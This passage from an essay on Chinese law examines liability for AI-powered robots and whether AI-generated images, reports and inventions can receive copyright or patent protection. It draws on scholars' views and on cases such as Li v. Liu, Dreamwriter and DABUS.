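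*Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) reports that Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined "layered liability" in June 2026 for harm caused by AI-powered robots. His court hears appeals from the Hangzhou Internet Court, so his view carries some weight, although it is not binding as a judgment or statute would be. The phrase suggests that several parties would be liable in turn or in shares, which would be compatible with Wu's premise if each of them is a person or a company. The phrase alone does not settle whether anyone has to pay the pedestrian when no party was at fault and the car had no provable defect.

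## Copyright and patents for what AI produces

If a robot is an object, it cannot own a copyright or a patent. The law still has to settle whether to protect what the robot produces, who counts as the author or inventor, and who owns the right. The author or inventor may not be the owner. When an engineer at a car company invents a better brake, for example, the company usually owns the patent. Wu uses this separation to argue for protecting a machine's output while denying that the machine is a legal person.

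### How Wu's view of copyright moved

Under Article 3 of China's Copyright Law, a work is an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that can take a definite form. Originality (独创性) means that the author made the work independently and with at least a little creative choice.

Later Chinese scholars often cite the 2017 essay for a bold reading of these requirements. They report that Wu considered content a protected work if a robot completed it independently, and that the rights would belong to the people who created the machine, by analogy with works employees make for their employer.

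The analogy is incomplete because an employee is a human author, and the law only transfers the copyright from that person to the company. If the robot really worked alone, there is no human author to transfer it from. The analogy is also hard to reconcile with Wu's own point that companies, unlike robots, consist of human beings.

Wang Qian, a copyright scholar, took the opposite view in the same issue of the journal. According to Li Yu (2023) in *中国におけるAI 生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察*, his main argument is that AI output results from applying algorithms, rules and templates, which leaves no room for creation or for an author's personality. Yu Wenwen (2022), in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属*, reports his further argument that copyright encourages authors by letting them control copying and earn money from it, and that an animal or a machine cannot respond to this encouragement.

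The argument about encouragement counts against giving rights to machines, which Wu never proposed, and the people who own or use a machine do respond to money. The argument about creation is a more serious problem for Wu. Templates no longer describe how image generators work, but Wang's basic claim is that a work needs a human creator, and better software does not refute that. Wang still held this position in June 2026, when an interview with him was published under a headline calling for "people-centred" intellectual property.

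Wu's 2020 article, 人工智能生成作品的著作权法之问 (roughly, "Questions for Copyright Law about AI-Generated Works"), partly answers the objection. In the passages Yu Wenwen quotes, Wu says lawyers should look for the elements of personality in AI creation. Wu argues that once a human is involved, the output expresses human thought, and copyright law cannot simply exclude it.

Wu reached the same conclusion in 2017 and 2020, but for different reasons. In 2017 he considered the output a work even though the robot could work independently, whereas in 2020 he justified protection by the human part in the process. Criticism like Wang's probably contributed to the change, and a Shenzhen judgment of December 2019 with much the same reasoning as his 2020 position may have too. In 2024 Wu returned to whether AI-generated content can have copyright in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性*. In *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则* (2024), an article on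 training data, he still calls AI output "works".

The 2020 position better explains how a machine-made work can have an owner. It holds that a human contributed the thought, the machine helped to carry it out, and the copyright belongs to a person or company. Wu's colleague Xu Xiaoben proposes a more elaborate approach in *论人工智能生成内容的著作权法平等保护* (2024), which would treat AI as a "formal" subject in legal reasoning, count human and machine together as the source of originality, and give the copyright to the user under rules such as those for joint or commissioned works. This seems unnecessary when the human contribution is enough by itself. When it is not, the AI supplies originality that no person contributed, so Wang's objection applies again.

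Yu Wenwen accepts Wu's approach as long as people control the process, but argues that it becomes harder to justify as their role shrinks. If an AI system chooses its own subject and gathers its own material, Yu would leave the output in the public domain. The software's developers already earn a return from copyright or patents on the program. Wu's phrase about human involvement sets no minimum, and every AI output involves at least a person switching the machine on.

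### A database report and a robot's stock news

Chinese courts had to answer these questions before Wu published his 2020 article. In *Feilin v. Baidu*, a Beijing law firm sued over an article about litigation in the film industry, which someone had reposted on a Baidu platform without the firm's name. The firm had used a legal database that automatically generates reports from a search. Baidu argued that the article was machine output.

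The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2019 that such a report could show some originality but was not a work, because only a human being can create a work. Neither the database's developer nor the user who typed in the search was its author. Li Yu notes that the court still opposed putting the report in the public domain and thought the user deserved some protection for the investment. The firm won its claim over the text its own lawyers had written. A commentator in China Daily's *Copyright concerning computer generated content put to test* thought the ruling was well grounded because only humans can currently express thoughts and feelings.

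Wu would have trouble accepting this result. The report is a work under his 2017 formula, and the database company owns it. There was also human involvement under his 2020 formula, since somebody designed the report and somebody chose the search terms. The court considered both contributions and found them too small. It seems right about the user, because a search term specifies what information the user wants but almost nothing about how to express it.

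The Shenzhen case concerned Dreamwriter, software that writes about 300,000 news items a year for the technology company Tencent. On 20 August 2018, Dreamwriter took about two minutes to produce a report on the morning's share trading, which Tencent published with a note that its robot had written the text automatically. Another company copied the report, including the note, onto its own website the same day.

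According to Li Yu, the court first found that the text's selection and analysis of market data had a clear structure, which was enough for some originality. It then considered how the text was produced. Tencent's team had chosen the types of data, the conditions that trigger an article, the templates, the body of sample language and how to train the checking software.

The difficulty was that nobody did anything during the two minutes of writing. The court answered that the software's operation reflected the team's earlier choices, and that it did not run without cause or by its own will. It attributed the gap between those choices and the writing to the nature of the tool. Treating the two minutes as the whole creative process would make the program the creator, which the court thought contrary to the facts.

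This is close to Wu's 2020 reasoning. In its later submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), China read the case in a similarly modest way, describing the report as the result of human intellectual activity with help from AI and dealing with autonomous output separately. The judgment fits the 2017 formula on ownership less well. A sister company had developed Dreamwriter and held the copyright in the software, but the court gave the copyright in the report to the Tencent company that used the software under licence, because that company had organised the team and the report reflected its intentions.

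### What the user did in *Li v. Liu*

*Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025) is about *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided on 27 November 2023. Li had used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce a realistic image of a young woman, and posted it online under a title meaning "the spring breeze brings tenderness". Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem on another site, without permission and with the watermark removed.

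Li began with one list of prompts for what the picture should contain and another for what it should leave out. The first list included the woman's appearance, her pose, the light and a look of film photography. Li also set technical parameters, including the image size and how closely the program should follow the prompts. After seeing the first result, Li changed the weight of one of the models that shaped the style, then changed the random seed (the number that fixes the program's starting noise), and then added more prompts. The last version was the picture in dispute.

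The court counted most of this as Li's intellectual contribution: imagining the woman, choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and selecting the final picture. It found the picture original because Li specified its elements and composition and then adjusted the results to suit personal taste. The program could not be an author because it is not a person. Its developers were not the authors either, because they had made a tool and had no part in deciding what this picture would show. Li therefore owned the copyright, and Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

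The picture would also be protected under Wu's 2020 test, because there was plenty of human involvement and the choice of light or pose shows personal elements. The test also suggests that Li is the owner, since the picture expresses Li's thoughts. The 2017 formula would instead give the rights to whoever created Stable Diffusion. That would be a bad rule for a program with millions of users, because one developer would own pictures it had never seen.

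But Wu's test also seems to allow a copyright claim from someone who types "a pretty girl in spring" and keeps the first result. He could reply that human involvement only keeps the picture from being excluded automatically, and that the user still has to show originality. The test would then leave courts to decide the hard questions of how many choices are enough and whether they concern the picture itself.

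### Whether a prompt is like a camera

The court compared AI to earlier tools, including the smartphone camera. A photographer does not draw each leaf but can still be the author of the photograph, even when the camera is powerful and easy to use.

Critics reply that photographers control the result in a way that prompters do not. In *驳人工智能“创作工具说”* (2024), Wen Tianji argues that an AI system is not a tool in the copyright sense because neither its designer nor its user can predict the specific expression it will produce. *机器中的作者与创作* (2024), an article on machines and authorship since photography, would require a sufficiently detailed plan and control over its execution, and would judge originality by these and not by how the finished product looks. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, add that the machine's part matters because it makes the link between the human act and the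 result less direct. Long prompts alone do not make that link direct.

Changing the random seed gave Li a different picture, but Li had no way of knowing what the new number would change. This was more like rolling dice again than moving a camera. The added prompts are better evidence of authorship, because Li had seen a picture, wanted something different and described the difference.

Supporters of the judgment fairly reply that critics ask more of AI users than of other artists. Friedmann contrasts the Beijing judgment with the US Copyright Office's refusal to register AI-generated images. Friedmann accuses the Office of a double standard because it expects AI users to have a complete conception and total control, although painters and photographers often have neither. Jiang Ge, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argues from the history of photography in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性:以用户的独创性表达为视角*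 (2024) that a machine can contribute a great deal without displacing the human author.

Neither side is quite convincing about the image as a whole. Li chose the kind of face, light and pose, but the program supplied the particular face and thousands of other details. A court could therefore protect such pictures only against exact or nearly exact copies. Li would still have won, since Liu used the picture itself, but someone who typed similar prompts and got a picture of a similar woman would be free to publish it.

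### Would protection do harm?

Even if a prompter can be an author, protecting AI output might be bad policy. Cao Bo, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* (2026) that Chinese courts and scholars increasingly favour copyright for AI-generated content, and that a later case, *Banxin*, followed *Li v. Liu*. Cao thinks this is a mistake. Copyright supports the production of knowledge by rewarding new work, leaving people free to spread and reuse knowledge within limits on the right, and giving publishers and broadcasters a stable role through related rights. Cao argues that protecting AI output would upset this system by distorting the rewards and leaving people less free to spread and reuse knowledge.

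The worry about free space is the strongest part of the argument. A person with an image generator can produce thousands of pictures in a day, and each one that meets the standard would be under copyright for decades. Jiang answers that copyright does not prevent independent creation, so an artist who happens to make a similar picture does not infringe. Jiang is right about the law, but the artist may still have to prove independent creation in court.

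Cao also predicts that natural science will become less precise, social science less varied and art less imaginative. These claims are harder to accept. Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, so a chemist can restate a result from an AI-written paper. If AI makes science less accurate, careless use is a more likely cause than copyright.

Cao proposes protecting compilations instead. Someone who selected and arranged a hundred AI pictures for a book would own the arrangement, and others could use the book without permission if they paid a fee set under the law. Li would get nothing for a single picture. The plan removes the need to measure how much a prompt contributed, but it would deny protection to a person who spent a week refining one image.

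He Tianxiang's *Three Obstacles to AI-Generated Content Copyrightability* (2026) raises the related problem of windfalls, in which users claim authorship without a real creative contribution. Wu's broad threshold could allow such windfalls because it does not require the reward to match the contribution.

In 2020 Wu proposed that developers be free to copy works for text and data mining without the owners' permission. Ding (2024), in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, argues that if training on other people's works is fair use, AI works should belong to the public domain. Wu wants both free training and protected output. The two are consistent, since a novelist may learn from library books and still own the novel. But developers, unlike the novelist, copy works wholesale, and it is reasonable to ask what the writers get in return. In his article on training data, Wu moves towards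 an answer by adding appropriate compensation, disclosure of the data and a way for owners to reserve their rights.

The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (2026) reports that they contain no rule on copyright in AI output or on training, because the drafters found too much disagreement. The accompanying commentary lists human creation as a requirement for any work, which favours Wang Qian's starting point. It does not specify whether prompting counts as creation, so lower courts could still follow *Li v. Liu* and may continue to differ.

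### Patents and the missing inventor

Wu turned to patents in 2019, in 人工智能生成发明的专利法之问 ("Questions for Patent Law about AI-Generated Inventions"). Patent law has stricter requirements than copyright law. An invention must be new, useful and inventive (not obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field). The inventor is the person who made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features.

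Suppose a shipyard's chemist asks an AI system for a coating that keeps barnacles off hulls. In one case, she notices a pattern in failed tests, tells the system to explore an unusual family of compounds, and alters the best candidate. In another, she types one sentence, and the system designs the coating and plans the tests that confirm it works.

The coating looks equally patentable in both versions. It doesn't have to express anyone's personality, so this question is easier than the one about pictures. A joint Japanese and Chinese study, *AIに係る知財法制に関する研究*, described protection for AI-generated inventions as the mainstream view. Under Wu's view of robots, the system cannot be the inventor, but it does not follow that the chemist invented anything.

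His copyright test cannot fill that gap, because typing a sentence is human involvement but hardly a creative contribution to the substantive features of a coating. In the first version, the chemist is the inventor, and the shipyard owns the patent because she made the invention as part of her job. In the second, there may be no inventor. The shipyard could still get the right by analogy with employment, but only if the legislature allowed a patent without a human inventor.

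The patent office has not taken that approach. Han Kun's *人工智能辅助发明的专利保护（一）* (2024) notes that the office's examination rules, as revised in 2023, already ruled out AI as an inventor. The office published draft guidelines on AI-related patents on 6 December 2024 and issued them on a trial basis at the end of that month. SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law centre, explains that the draft distinguishes AI-assisted inventions from AI-generated ones. A person who contributed creatively to an AI-assisted invention can be its inventor, but the AI system cannot be the inventor of an AI-generated one. In its explanation of the draft, the office describes the guidelines as an interpretation of existing patent law, so they could not create a new kind of ownership.

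The shipyard would therefore be tempted to name the chemist in both versions. Examiners do not usually investigate who actually made an invention, so a false name may be discovered only if a competitor challenges the patent.

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler refused to take that route. He filed patent applications around the world for a drink container and a flashing signal light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor and claiming the patents for himself. South Africa, which does not examine whether an invention is new or inventive, granted a patent in 2021. Courts in the United States, Britain and Taiwan ruled against him. According to *生成式AI產生的發明，可以申請專利嗎？* (2025), the Taiwanese court reasoned that invention is a human mental activity and that an inventor must be a natural person. WIPO updated its survey of the cases again in August 2026, in *人工智能与发明人资格（SCP/37/5的更新）*.

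Thaler and Wu both want a human to own what a machine produces, but Thaler tries to achieve this by calling the machine the inventor. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took an approach closer to Wu's. It let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted his machine, DABUS, to generate the invention. The court thus treated a fairly small human role as sufficient for inventorship, much as Wu's 2020 article does for copyright.

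AI also affects the test for inventiveness. If every chemist has a system that can screen a million compounds, a coating that would have seemed ingenious in 2015 may now be routine. In *论人工智能发明可专利性的法律标准* (2020), Zhang Yang cites a 2018 discussion between Wu and two other specialists, and thinks the existing framework can handle novelty, inventiveness and usefulness. In *AIGC對發明人認定標準的挑戰與應對* (2025), Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin propose accepting a smaller creative contribution from the human inventor and assuming a more capable skilled person when judging what is obvious. Doing both is sensible, because the first alone would let companies patent large numbers of routine results.

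In July 2026 China's patent office treated much of this as unsettled. According to China News Service's *中国国家知识产权局：将指导建设人工智能领域专利池* (2026), its deputy head, Rui Wenbiao, promised that the office would further study whether AI output is patentable and who may apply, and said it would revise the guidelines in due course.

The Supreme People's Court took a firmer position six weeks later. Yicai reports that under its September opinions, a person who contributed creatively to the substantive features of an invention is the inventor, even if they used AI. The opinions also say that courts should not treat an invention as patentable subject matter if no natural person made a substantial contribution. The chemist's one-sentence coating would therefore probably be ruled unpatentable before the question of ownership arose. This joins two questions that Wu's approach keeps separate, because whether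 the law protects the coating now depends on whether a human helped to invent it.
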